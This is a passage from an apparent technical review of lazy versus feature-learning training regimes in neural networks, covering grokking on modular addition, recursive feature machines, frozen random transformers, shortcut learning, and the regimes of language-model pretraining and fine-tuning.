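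The standard parameterization gives a fixed kernel in the infinite-width limit, but ordinary networks that use it learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) attributes this to their finite width and to larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows. The theorem also assumes that the number of training steps doesn't grow with width, so a wide network could be lazy at first and learn features much later, as in grokking.

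Yang and Hu compared the lazy and feature-learning limits on Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. Their network has one linear hidden layer. It receives the average of the one-hot encoded context words and learns to distinguish the word that appeared in that context from randomly drawn ones. The hidden values for a word serve as its features.

The test consists of analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman", which is "king". To answer, the features of "woman" are subtracted from those of "queen" and the features of "man" are added. The answer is the word whose features have the largest inner product with the result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on each of two Wikipedia samples, text8 and the larger fil9.

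| Network | text8 | fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 neurons, μP | 41.58 | 54.24 |
| 1,024 neurons, μP | 42.56 | 55.69 |
| Infinite width, μP | 43.31 | 56.45 |
| Infinite width, lazy | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros follow from the theory, because the features stay random in the lazy limit. For text8, the test then amounts to picking one of about 71,000 words at random. This would happen even if the lazy network predicted missing words well, because the test uses only the features. The μP results are more informative. Accuracy rose slightly with width and was highest in the infinite limit.

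A second experiment tested predictions instead of features. Networks first trained on many small classification tasks with handwritten characters, then received one example each of five new characters. The lazy limit of the linear network classified 41.7% of new images correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, and the feature-learning limit did significantly better. Neither task has a compact rule like modular addition, so these experiments show that infinitely wide networks can learn useful features, but they don't show that such networks can assemble those features into an algorithm.

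### Whether features agree across widths

If μP keeps the strength of feature learning constant, networks of different widths should learn similar features. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this with image classifiers and language models in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They compared training losses, predictions on individual test examples, distributions of values inside the networks, and similarities between the hidden features of different inputs across widths. For transformers, they also compared attention patterns.

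Beyond a certain width, all of these nearly matched. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, a width of about 128 was enough for this agreement to last a full pass through the data. ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs, required about 512, and a language model trained on Wikipedia text required about 4,000. The 1/√N scaling did not produce this agreement.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks fell behind wide ones as training went on. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks didn't close the gap to a single wide one, so width does more than reduce random variation between runs.

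Agreement also weakened when Vyas and colleagues trained on the same examples repeatedly. Overfitting then increased the differences between networks, and wider networks did not always do better. This limits what the study implies for modular addition, where networks usually train on the same few thousand pairs for thousands of epochs.

### Why a plain width sweep cannot settle the matter

Experiments that vary the size of networks on modular arithmetic have given conflicting results about how capacity affects the delay before generalization. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small models underfitted division modulo 127, medium-sized models generalized immediately, and larger ones grokked, generalizing only after a delay. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026), networks with a bottleneck went from failing to memorize, to memorizing without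 grokking, to grokking with a shrinking delay as capacity increased.

Chance also has a large effect. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports ten runs at each of 19 widths for modulus 199, using networks with about 100,000 to 10 million weights. Of these 190 runs, 157 generalized without a delay and 30 with one, while three remained unresolved. Every width had at least one run without a delay. A sweep with one run per width could easily have shown a trend that was only noise.

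A width sweep, even one with many runs, usually changes the strength of feature learning as well. Suppose the hidden layers are made ten times as wide under the standard parameterization, and the network is trained with Adam at the same learning rate. The initial weights between hidden layers are then about 3.2 times smaller, but each weight's update stays the same size. Each hidden neuron also sums ten times as many coordinated changes, so a single step moves its value about ten times as far. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate lowered in inverse proportion to the width to keep training stable, the features instead move less as the width grows. Widening the network therefore strengthens feature learning in the Adam sweep and makes training lazier in the gradient descent sweep, although both appear to vary only the width.

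For this reason, *LpWM* (2026), a study of models that learn to predict their environment, compares widths under μP, with Adam's learning rate inversely proportional to width. *Spectral Reach* (2026) repeats its image classification experiments under μP "to disentangle width from feature-learning intensity", using five transformers with widths between 96 and 384.

There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on modular addition. In the nearest comparison, by Chizat and colleagues, extra neurons made it harder to imitate a three-neuron network when the output was divided by √N, but not when it was divided by N. A similar test on modular addition would vary the width and the output scale α separately under μP, use many random seeds, and measure how much the relative similarities in the kernel changed in each run.

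The claim that very wide networks cannot form algorithms is therefore justified only for scalings that make them lazy. With one-hot inputs and the 1/√N scaling, an infinitely wide network has a fixed, symmetric kernel, so the lower bound by Mohamadi and colleagues applies. The bound doesn't apply under μP because the kernel changes with the data.

Width itself doesn't remove the structured solution either. Mohamadi and colleagues extend their network of 8p neurons to larger widths by copying every neuron and shrinking the copies' weights. A squaring neuron's contribution is a product of three weights, so a thousand copies with weights a tenth of the size give the same output. Their bound on the test error grows as the square of the width and the sixth power of the largest weight. Copying lowers the largest weight enough to cancel the extra width's effect on the bound, so their guarantee for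 networks with small weights is as good for a very wide network as for one with 8p neurons.

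## Algorithms obtained with frozen weights or with kernels

Some models solve modular addition, or another task with a short rule, while nearly all their weights stay at random values. Others do it without a neural network. These models may be counterexamples to the claim that a compact algorithm needs feature learning, depending on how much of the solution came from the training answers and how much was built into the model's design.

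### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas trained only the embedding and unembedding of a two-layer transformer and froze everything else at its random initial values. The unembedding is the output layer that turns the last hidden values into scores. For addition modulo 199 at a width of 1,024, these two layers contain less than 2% of the weights.

They also tried three other tasks. In the recall task, the input is a list of markers, each followed by a value, and the network must return the value that followed a given marker. The other two tasks are adding ten-digit decimal numbers and deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced. The table shows the median test accuracy over ten runs.

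| Task | Both ends trained, width 1,024 | Both ends trained, width 16 | All weights trained, width 16 | Only the output layer trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Recall | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% |
| Brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

Only the last column shows a model with fixed features. Its scores on recall and decimal addition match those of a transformer whose attention adds up all the earlier symbols (17.7% and 26.4%). On brackets, that cruder transformer does better, with 97.3%.

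In the first column, the features change because every hidden value depends on the embedding, which is trained while the intermediate weights stay frozen. The embedding weights started at a typical size of 0.02, and the optimizer, a variant of Adam, took steps of about 0.001, so a few dozen steps could replace an embedding completely. Training lasted at least 45,000 steps on modular addition and 10,000 on the other three tasks.

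For modular addition, the trained embeddings place the 199 symbols on circles, which is the first step of the Fourier algorithm. Zhong and Andreas report that two further measurements are consistent with the Clock. The perfect test score by itself is weaker evidence of what the network learned, because the training set contained 95% of the table. A lookup table that treated (a, b) and (b, a) as the same pair would get about 95% of the test pairs right.

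The frozen layers can handle the remaining computation because, once the symbols lie on circles, the scores are smooth functions of a few coordinates, which random features can approximate well. The hidden values are consistent with this, since their variation is concentrated in fewer directions than in a fully trained transformer. Ten directions account for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 42% in the fully trained model, and for 45% in the second layer, compared with 14%. The ten most variable neurons account for only about 3%, so the computation doesn't take place in a small subnetwork. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection, because training picks out a few directions along which the random layers already compute something useful.

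The failure at width 16 shows that, on this task, training with frozen weights requires a wider network than full training does. In principle, six dimensions are enough for modular addition, since three copies of the Pizza method need two each. A fully trained network of width 16 can build nearly the whole mechanism, but training a frozen one can only select from what the random weights already compute, and at width 16 that is too little. In another test, frozen transformers of width 512 learned to imitate other random transformers. Their error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

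Freezing weights hurts performance more on tasks without a short rule. When memorizing random associations, the frozen transformer stored 0.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with 2.9 for a fully trained one. On simple children's stories, a frozen transformer with about 10 million trainable weights predicted text about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The frozen transformer's own stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

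Training only the embedding gave perfect scores on recall, decimal addition and brackets. On modular addition, it got 68.3% of the training pairs and 1.2% of the test pairs right, so for this task the output layer also has to learn which directions correspond to which answer. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a random network contains enough varied nonlinear functions to add numbers already encoded as points on a circle. Here, training supplied that encoding.

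### Recursive feature machines

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) obtained sudden generalization on modular arithmetic with kernel machines, without a network or gradient descent. Their method, the recursive feature machine, uses a similarity function with an adjustable matrix M, such as k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)², where x is the one-hot encoding of a pair (a, b). The procedure has four steps.

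1. Set M to the identity matrix, which treats all input positions alike.
2. Fit a kernel machine f(x) = Σ_i a_i k(x, x_i) exactly to the training answers.
3. At each training example, compute the gradient of f with respect to the input. Multiply this gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix, and average the matrices over the training set. The result is the average gradient outer product, which is large in directions where a small change in the input changes the prediction a lot.
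4. Replace M with the square root of this matrix and return to step 2.

This is as if the estate agent fitted a price formula, checked which boxes affected the prices most, and then gave those boxes more weight when judging which flats are alike. Between updates the machine is an ordinary kernel machine, but each update changes the kernel using the training answers, so M serves as the learned features.

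With p = 61, the first round uses a symmetric fixed kernel, and its test accuracy is close to zero, as expected from the theory. The training loss is zero in every round because step 2 fits the data exactly. The test loss and test accuracy hardly change for about eight rounds, and then accuracy rises steeply to 100%. Mallinar and colleagues also checked the error on the correct answer's score alone, in case the average over 61 scores hid earlier progress, and that error stayed flat just as long.

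### What the learned matrix does

The final M has four blocks. The two that compare symbols in the same position have one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so their entries depend only on whether the two symbols are identical. The other two compare a symbol in the first position with one in the second. They are circulant, meaning their entries are constant along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. For addition, the entry for symbols a and b′ therefore depends only on a − b′ modulo p, so we can write it as c(a − b′).

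A short calculation shows why this helps. For two pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) that share no symbols in the same position, the similarity is, apart from a small constant inside the brackets,

[c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b)]².

The two terms are the same entry of c exactly when a + b = a′ + b′ modulo p. For example, modulo 7 the pairs (5, 4) and (3, 6) both sum to 2, and both differences, 5 − 6 and 3 − 4, equal 6. If the values of c are random with mean zero, the square is on average twice as large for pairs with equal sums as for other pairs. The kernel thus assigns higher similarity to pairs with the same sum, without using information about which answer goes with which sum.

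The calculation doesn't require any particular c, and Mallinar and colleagues confirmed this by experiment. They transformed the inputs with a circulant matrix of random numbers, then trained a standard Gaussian kernel machine once, without updating the kernel. It generalized, and did better than the recursive feature machine that learned its matrix. The same method worked for multiplication after they ordered the symbols by their logarithms modulo p.

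So a fixed kernel can learn modular addition from part of the table. The random numbers in c contain no information about the task, but their arrangement encodes which symbols are neighbours on the circle. Specifying a circular order of 61 symbols takes about 270 bits, which the designers provided here. In the recursive feature machine, the same information comes from the training answers.

Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine using circulant matrices can carry out the Fourier algorithm exactly. The proof assumes training on the complete table and a separate, specially constructed matrix for each answer, whereas the experiments use one matrix for all answers. The proof connects the learned features to the algorithm but doesn't explain generalization from half a table.

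### Whether the early phase is lazy

The same experiments bear on the dispute about grokking. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far the blocks of M were from being circulant, and how closely M resembled its final value. Both measures improved steadily from the first rounds, while test accuracy was still flat. They conclude that a move from lazy to feature learning can't be a general explanation of grokking. This is right for recursive feature machines, because their features change after every fit.

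The evidence from Mallinar and colleagues is less clear for networks. They trained two-layer networks of 1,024 squaring neurons on half the table, and these also ended with block-circulant features. The similarity between the networks' features and their final features rose almost linearly from the start of training. The circulant pattern appeared early for multiplication and division but late for addition and subtraction. Mohamadi and colleagues, by contrast, found that the NTK of a similar network barely changed until the network had fitted its data. The two groups measured different quantities, and Mallinar and colleagues used strong weight decay, which can shorten or remove a lazy phase. Neither result contradicts the conditions Kumar and colleagues gave, since those conditions require a lazy start.

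Both sides agree that generalization on this task follows a change in features. Recursive feature machines strengthen that conclusion because they separate the change in features from the other changes that happen in a network. Their training loss is always zero and they use no weight decay, so neither changes in training loss nor shrinking weights can explain the jump in generalization.

### When changing features learn only part of the rule

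A kernel that learns features can still learn less than the full algorithm. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained recursive feature machines for addition modulo 61 on every pair except the 61 doubles (a, a). The training set contained 98% of the table, but test accuracy on the doubles was 0%. When they moved one random pair from the training set to the test set, test accuracy with a Gaussian kernel rose to 98%.

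In the training set without the doubles, every pair (a, b) appears along with its mirror image (b, a), which has the same sum. After training on this set, M had strong entries only for comparing a symbol with itself and with the same symbol in the other position. In the formula above, c is then large only at zero, so two pairs with different symbols in each position are most similar when they are mirror images. The machine therefore acted as a lookup table that matches each pair to its reverse. It had no entry for a double, because a double's mirror image is the double itself, which was not in the training set.

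Removing a random pair but not its mirror image breaks the symmetry. When Tomàs and colleagues removed pairs together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero however many they removed. The quadratic kernel needed more random pairs moved than the Gaussian one. Its accuracy reached 62% after they had moved 100 and 91% after 200.

They then reversed the experiment, starting the machine with the matrix from a swap-only run and training it on a random half of the table modulo 29, normally a suitable training set. It answered a test pair correctly if and only if the pair's mirror image was in the training set, so the initial features had limited what the machine could learn from later updates.

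Other reflections also preserve the sum, such as replacing (a, b) with (b − k, a + k) for a fixed k. A machine that started with the features of one such reflection got all the doubles right, because the reflection turns each double into a training pair. A partial rule can therefore reach 100% accuracy on held-out pairs if it happens to work for the pairs chosen for testing.

Tomàs and colleagues present these results as experimental findings without a proof, and the results cover kernels rather than networks. The training sets were also carefully chosen. With a random half of the table and the usual starting matrix, the machine learns the whole rule. Still, the results show that features can change a great deal in response to the data and produce little more than a lookup table.

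### Putting items in order with a fixed kernel

Transitive ordering, a classic test of reasoning in humans and animals, is the task of inferring A > C from A > B and B > C. It has an additive solution, so a fixed kernel can solve it. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports that networks with no transitive structure before training learned to generalize perfectly on this task.

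Suppose a kernel machine is trained on five ranked items, A to E, using only neighbouring pairs, in both orders. The correct answer is +1 if the first item ranks higher and −1 if it ranks lower. The similarity of two pairs is 3 if they are identical, 1 if they have the same item in one position, and 0 otherwise. Solving its equations gives each item a value, and the prediction for an untrained pair is the first item's value minus the second's.

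| Item | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The prediction for (B, D) is 0.4, which is correct because it is positive, even though the two items never occurred together and each won one comparison and lost another. The predictions for all the other new pairs are also correct. For the training pair (A, B), the values contribute only 0.4 of the required 1, and the part of the kernel that matches identical pairs contributes the other 0.6. This memorized part makes the values smaller but does not change their order.

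The kernel machine learned the ranking from the training answers. It didn't have to learn that each item has one value or that the answer depends on the difference between two values, because the encoding and the kernel already restrict predictions for new pairs to this form. A list of five values saves little space here, since it is no shorter than the training answers, but it can also be used to answer every other question about the items.

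Transitive equivalence, by contrast, has no additive solution. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks on it, varying only the size of the initial weights. Networks in the lazy regime failed, as the theory predicts, while those in the feature-learning regime generalized correctly. Ordering doesn't require feature learning.

### Rules about symbols the model has never seen

Fixed features succeed most clearly on rules about whether symbols match. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies templates, which are strings with placeholders. The simplest task has two templates. Strings made from αα, such as AA and BB, have the answer +1, and strings made from αβ, such as AB and BA, have the answer −1. The test uses symbols that never occurred in training, so the model has to answer +1 for CC and −1 for CD without having seen C or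 D. Short programs can also be written as templates, with placeholders for the variable names.

They proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer can solve any such task with numerical answers when only its last layer is trained, given enough varied data. All its features are random and fixed, so it is a true kernel machine. The same type of model scored 0.4% on modular addition.

The difference arises because a random transformer uses the same embedding for a symbol wherever the symbol occurs, and its attention layer multiplies the embeddings at different positions with each other. In CC, both positions hold the same random vector, whose product with itself is large, while in CD they hold two unrelated vectors, whose product is close to zero in a wide network. The layer therefore responds differently to a match and a mismatch before any training, whatever the symbols are. The last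 layer only has to learn which response goes with which answer.

A fully connected network, in which every input entry has its own weight into each neuron, has no such comparison. With one-hot inputs, C in the first position and C in the second position have separate, independently drawn weights. If C and D never occurred in training, their inputs were always zero, so these weights received no gradient. The network then has no way to tell CC from CD. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that such networks fail on unseen symbols for any amount of data, even if training changes all the weights. On this task, a transformer with fixed features can thus generalize where a fully connected network that learns features can't. (The lazy networks of Tong and Pehlevan could judge sameness because their symbols weren't one-hot.)

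Both architectures treat all symbols alike, but their symmetries differ. Renaming the symbols in the first position but not the second leaves the fully connected network unchanged, on average, yet destroys all information about matches. A transformer is unaffected only by renamings that apply to every position at once, and these preserve matches.

Kernel regression can use this information whenever the templates have different similarity profiles. For example, a fully connected kernel counts only the positions where two strings have the same symbol, so it gives the new string CC the same similarity to the training strings AA and AB: κ(0), the value for no shared symbols. The transformer's kernel gives two different values, and CC's similarities to most of the training set resemble those of AA. The prediction for CC is then close to the average answer for strings of AA's template.

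The proof of the guarantee uses a cosine as the nonlinearity, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues expect most others to work. The error bound has one term that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of examples n, and a second that shrinks as 1/√ρ with their diversity ρ, where no symbol fills the placeholders of a template in more than one in ρ examples. Making the second term ten times smaller therefore requires a hundred times the diversity. In their experiments, generalization began only with large training sets, even on very simple tasks.

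They reduced the data requirement by adding one trainable number to each attention head. This number strengthens the direct comparison of embeddings, and with it the transformer needed about a tenth of the data on several tasks. Wide transformers also failed to learn to copy an unseen symbol to the output, because early training changes the weights only along the embeddings of symbols in the training data, and a new symbol's embedding is nearly perpendicular to all of these. A second added number fixed this by providing a direct path for copying.

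Matching doesn't help with modular addition, though. A comparison between positions shows whether a equals b, but it gives the same result for every pair of different numbers, so it can't be used to work out their sum.

### Supplying the waves in advance

If learning the Fourier features delays generalization on modular addition, a network that starts with them should generalize sooner. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, tested this with one-layer transformers of width 128, trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. They initialized the embeddings with sines and cosines of a few frequencies and kept the embeddings trainable.

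They combined this with a "spherical" design, which rescales the hidden values to length 1 after every operation and scores answers by the angle between vectors. The table shows how many runs exceeded 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs, and the average time for those runs.

| Design | Initial embeddings | Weight decay | Successful runs | Mean epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | Yes | 2 of 10 | 44,100 |
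| Ordinary | Waves | No | 0 of 10 | – |
| Ordinary | Waves | Yes | 8 of 10 | 28,550 |
| Spherical | Random | No | 10 of 10 | 1,240 |
| Spherical | Waves | No | 10 of 10 | 720 |

The waves helped in both designs, but much less than the change of design did. In the ordinary design, they weren't enough without weight decay. An embedding covers only the first step of the Fourier algorithm. The later layers still have to learn to multiply the waves and read off the answer, but they can instead use the waves to memorize the training pairs.

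Some results suggest that the match between the waves and the task matters little in the spherical design. Five random sets of frequencies all worked, with averages between 760 and 880 epochs. The network also learned multiplication in 10 of 10 runs, although waves in the ordinary order of the numbers don't suit multiplication. But it succeeded in only 1 of 10 runs on subtraction and in none on addition modulo 59, where Hampton and colleagues kept the same frequencies. They ran no comparison without the waves for the other operations, so the cause of these failures is unknown.

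Mallinar and colleagues saw a larger benefit when they transformed the inputs of a two-layer network with a random circulant matrix. With 17.5% of the table for training, the network reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while the same network with one-hot inputs didn't reach it in 3,000. The effect may be larger because the transformation is a permanent part of the input, so training can't undo it, and because the neurons square their inputs, which also supplies the products. Neither group tested these explanations.

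### Learned or given

Randomly renaming the symbols distinguishes features learned in training from features built into the design. The recursive feature machine starts with an M that treats all symbols alike, so it would do as well on a renamed addition table as on the real one. The Gaussian kernel with circulant inputs would do worse on the renamed table, because its circle would put the wrong symbols next to each other. The counting argument of Mohamadi and colleagues implies that the kernel's squared error, averaged over all renamings, is hardly lower than a lookup table's.

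The fixed kernels for ordering and matching pass this test. The ordering kernel works for any ranking of the items, and the matching kernel works for symbols that were not in the training data. Their designs include the operation that every version of the task needs, which is a difference of values for ordering and a comparison of symbols for matching, but not the answers to a particular table. A network can therefore acquire a short, general rule without feature learning if its architecture and input encoding already provide the features the rule uses. One-hot symbols and random weights don't provide a circular order, so for modular addition the features have to come from the training answers or from a designer who knows the order.

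## When feature learning still ends in heuristics, including in large language models

A network can change its features a great deal and still not acquire a compact algorithm. This happened with the recursive feature machine that learned only to match each pair with its mirror image. It also happens in misgrokking, when a network leaves a good lazy solution for a worse sparse one. Feature learning adapts the features to the training data, so it helps only to the extent that those features also suit new inputs. Large language models seem to learn features throughout pretraining, yet much of their arithmetic appears to rely on partial rules.

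### Shortcuts

Suppose a network is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds are in front of water and 95% of the landbirds are in front of land. Classifying by background is right for 95% of these photographs, but it fails for a duck on a lawn. Simple rules like this are called shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel to explain why networks tend to learn them.

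Their theory covers linear networks and inputs that form clusters scattered around their means. If the means are perpendicular and have length 1, the direction of a cluster with a share π of the data has the eigenvalue v + π, where v is the average variance within the clusters. After training with squared error, the network's weight in that direction has size π/(v + π). The table applies these formulas to two large clusters with 45% of the data each, where the shortcut works, and two small ones with 5% each, where it fails.

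| Variance v | Learning speed, large ÷ small | Final weight, large cluster | Final weight, small cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The large clusters dominate after training because of the scatter within the clusters, which means that a large weight on a rarely useful direction adds noise to every other prediction. With v = 0.1, the network misclassifies about 2% of new inputs from the large clusters and 20% from the small ones. The network also always learns the large clusters faster, but this doesn't explain the final imbalance, since the first row has the greatest difference in speed and nearly equal final weights.

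Leaving the lazy regime doesn't help in this model. Every linear network that minimizes the squared error computes the same linear function, however far its features have moved. A nonlinear network could in principle build a better feature, such as the shape of a beak, so the result doesn't show whether feature learning would help there.

Lim and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on a large photograph collection, on the bird photographs. It recognized 93% of the waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land, and it mistook 24% of the landbirds on water for waterbirds. They also measured kernel-task alignment during training and found that the kernel was better aligned with the "shortcut labels", the answers the network tended to give, than with the correct ones. This evidence is modest, because the difference in alignment under cross-entropy loss averaged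 only 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 between runs, and Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels after looking at the network's predictions. They also didn't compare lazy training with feature learning, so the experiment doesn't show which is more prone to shortcuts.

### Sparse features for a smooth target

Feature learning can do harm even when the training data contain no misleading pattern. Fully connected networks classify images better with lazy training, whereas modern image architectures do better with feature learning. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022), Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues attributed the advantage of lazy training in fully connected networks to the number of distinct neurons each solution uses.

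A ReLU neuron's output has a crease where the neuron switches on. When training starts from small weights or uses weight decay, a two-layer network tends to end up with at most about as many distinct neurons as training examples, so its output has a limited number of sharp creases. An infinitely wide lazy network spreads its output over neurons pointing in every direction, whose creases blend into a smoother function. The lazy solution is therefore closer to a target that is smooth in all directions.

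Petrini and colleagues estimated the size of the effect for random smooth targets on a sphere. For inputs with 11 coordinates and a sufficiently smooth target, the squared error falls as n^(−2.2) for the NTK and as n^(−1.3) for feature learning, where n is the number of training examples. Ten times as much data divides the error by about 160 for the NTK and by about 20 for feature learning. For rough targets the two rates are the same. The derivation isn't fully rigorous, but their simulations agreed with it.

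For images, the relevant smoothness means that small deformations should hardly change the output, since a slightly stretched photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Petrini and colleagues found that such deformations changed the outputs of feature-learning networks more than those of lazy ones, and they consider this a plausible cause of the feature-learning networks' lower accuracy. The sparse solution uses fewer neurons and is in that sense a shorter description of the training data. But a shorter description helps only if the target has a short description of the same kind, as modular addition does in terms of waves.

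### Features that follow the training examples too closely

An intermediate strength of feature learning can work best. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers with many combinations of output scale α and learning rate, and compared only settings that reached over 99% training accuracy. Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 peaked at an intermediate α for every network. For one network, the best accuracy was 53.6% at the usual α = 1 and 59.8% at α = 1/16. The usual setting was therefore too lazy for that network, but reducing α much further also lowered accuracy.

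Their explanation is that when a two-layer ReLU network starts from very small weights, its neurons turn towards the average of the training examples in one class before the loss falls much. The smaller the initial weights, the longer this phase lasts and the closer the neurons get to that average. But the average of a finite sample points in a different direction from the true average. Suppose the true average has length 1 and each example has noise of size 0.1 in each of 1,000 coordinates. The average of 10 examples then contains noise of length 0.1 × √(1,000/10) = 1 and lies about 45° from the true direction. With 1,000 examples, the angle is about 6°.

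Yeom and colleagues call the resulting error over-alignment. Larger initial weights let the neurons move away from the average more easily, but they also increase ordinary overfitting. In their theory, the best α falls as the training set grows, because the average becomes more reliable. Experiments with small convolutional networks followed the predicted trend.

The experiments are stronger than this explanation. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and it assumes that the training examples are unusually easy to separate. Also, without prior knowledge of the true direction, the average of the examples is the best estimate of it that they can provide in this data model. Moving away from the average therefore helps only if something pushes the neurons in a useful direction, and the theorem doesn't identify what that would be.

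Given this result, we should not conclude from the earlier experiments that smaller initialization is always better for learning compact algorithms. Those experiments used tasks with exact rules and noiseless answers, which CIFAR-100 lacks. When Tong and Pehlevan trained networks to compare CIFAR-100 photographs, the network with the strongest feature learning also did worst.

### What has been measured, and in which networks

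The most direct way to determine a network's regime is to track its kernel through training. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for standard image classifiers in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, comparing kernels with the cosine measure described earlier.

In Zhou and colleagues' main example, the kernel changed quickly for about 2,000 steps and slowly afterwards. Fort and colleagues had earlier described the slow phase as lazy. Zhou and colleagues found that the kernel kept moving during this phase, but only within a narrow region. Beyond a certain point, the distance between two late kernels did not increase with the number of steps separating them.

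To test whether this late movement mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained a network normally up to some step, then replaced it with its linearized model and continued training to step 10,000. Switching later generally gave better final test accuracy, even after step 2,000. So a kernel that looks almost settled can still be changing in ways that improve generalization. They also report a case in which the kernel kept evolving without two clear phases.

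### The regime of language-model pretraining

The evidence for large language models is less direct. Much of it concerns the parameterizations developers use, which are designed to keep feature learning equally strong as models grow. The maximal update parameterization (μP) does this as width increases. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to depth with a parameterization called CompleteP.

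A transformer passes a list of hidden values through a series of blocks, and each block adds something to the list. With L blocks, the update is

h_new = h + L^(−q) F(h),

where F is what the block computes and the exponent q sets how much its contribution shrinks with depth. Values of q between ½ and 1 keep the hidden values stable at the start of training.

A block with two weights shows why q matters. Let F(h) = w₂w₁h, with weights of about size 1, and suppose a training step changes both by δ. The product w₂w₁ then changes by (w₁ + w₂)δ + δ². The first term is the linear approximation, and a lazy model leaves out the second. If the L blocks together are to change the hidden values by a fixed amount, each must contribute about 1/L, so L^(−q)δ has to be about 1/L and δ about L^(q−1). With q = ½, δ is about 1/√L, which makes the nonlinear part about 10% of the linear one for 100 blocks and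 1% for 10,000. With q = 1, δ doesn't shrink as L grows. CompleteP uses q = 1, and Dey and colleagues show that only this choice keeps every layer from becoming linear in its own weights as depth grows.

"Lazy" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. With q = ½, each block becomes nearly linear in its own weights, but the blocks together still change the hidden values by a fixed amount, and later blocks act on the values that earlier ones have changed. The whole model therefore doesn't have to become a kernel machine, though it loses some of the benefit of nonlinear blocks.

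Dey and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion weights outside the embedding layers. The table shows the validation loss of the largest models, which have two different shapes but about the same number of weights.

| Parameterization | 32 layers | 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| μP, no adjustment for depth | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| q = ½ | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| CompleteP, q = 1 | 2.286 | 2.330 |

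CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation in the 32-layer shape and 34.4% less in the 179-layer one. Dey and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings on two-layer models, and those settings remained good for deep models only under CompleteP. They attribute its growing advantage over μP to this difference, so the savings don't measure feature learning. They tested the claim about laziness itself in a toy model with a width of one, where the q = ½ version approached its linear approximation at the predicted rate.

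Scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as training gets longer, offer another indirect clue. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, analysed a model in which a lazy network's loss falls as t^(−s), where t is training time. The exponent s is small if much of the target lies in directions that the initial kernel learns slowly. If s is below 1, feature learning improves the rate to t^(−2s/(1+s)). With s = 0.4, reducing the loss tenfold takes about 320 times as long in the lazy regime and 56 times as long with feature learning. If s is above 1, feature learning can lower the loss but doesn't change the exponent.

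Bordelon and colleagues confirmed the difference with fully connected networks on artificial functions and convolutional networks on images. They note that real datasets usually have s below 1. A power law in a language model's loss is therefore compatible with either lazy or feature-learning training. Telling the two apart requires comparing the measured exponent with the one the initial kernel predicts.

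Their model also shows that feature learning may only change the strength of features, without letting them span any function that the initial features didn't. The network learns faster because training strengthens the useful directions, without building anything like the waves used in the Fourier algorithm. A better scaling exponent is therefore evidence of feature learning, but it doesn't show whether the network has found a rule.

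Modern pretraining is probably well outside the lazy regime, given these results and the agreement across widths that Vyas and colleagues found in language models under μP. This is an inference from design, loss curves and smaller networks, since none of these studies tracked the kernel of a large language model through pretraining.

### The regime of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, can be lazy even if pretraining was not. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi and colleagues tested whether the NTK, computed at the pretrained weights, described fine-tuning on 14 language tasks. It often did when they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, for example by adding "It was ..." to a film review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible".

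The phrasing matters because a pretrained model already gives sensible words a reasonable probability. Fine-tuning then needs to change the output only a little, which makes training lazier by the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. This evidence for laziness is more direct than the evidence about pretraining, but it comes from small training sets. Fine-tuning on much more data, or on a task unlike anything in pretraining, requires larger changes to the weights, so the kernel description may fail.

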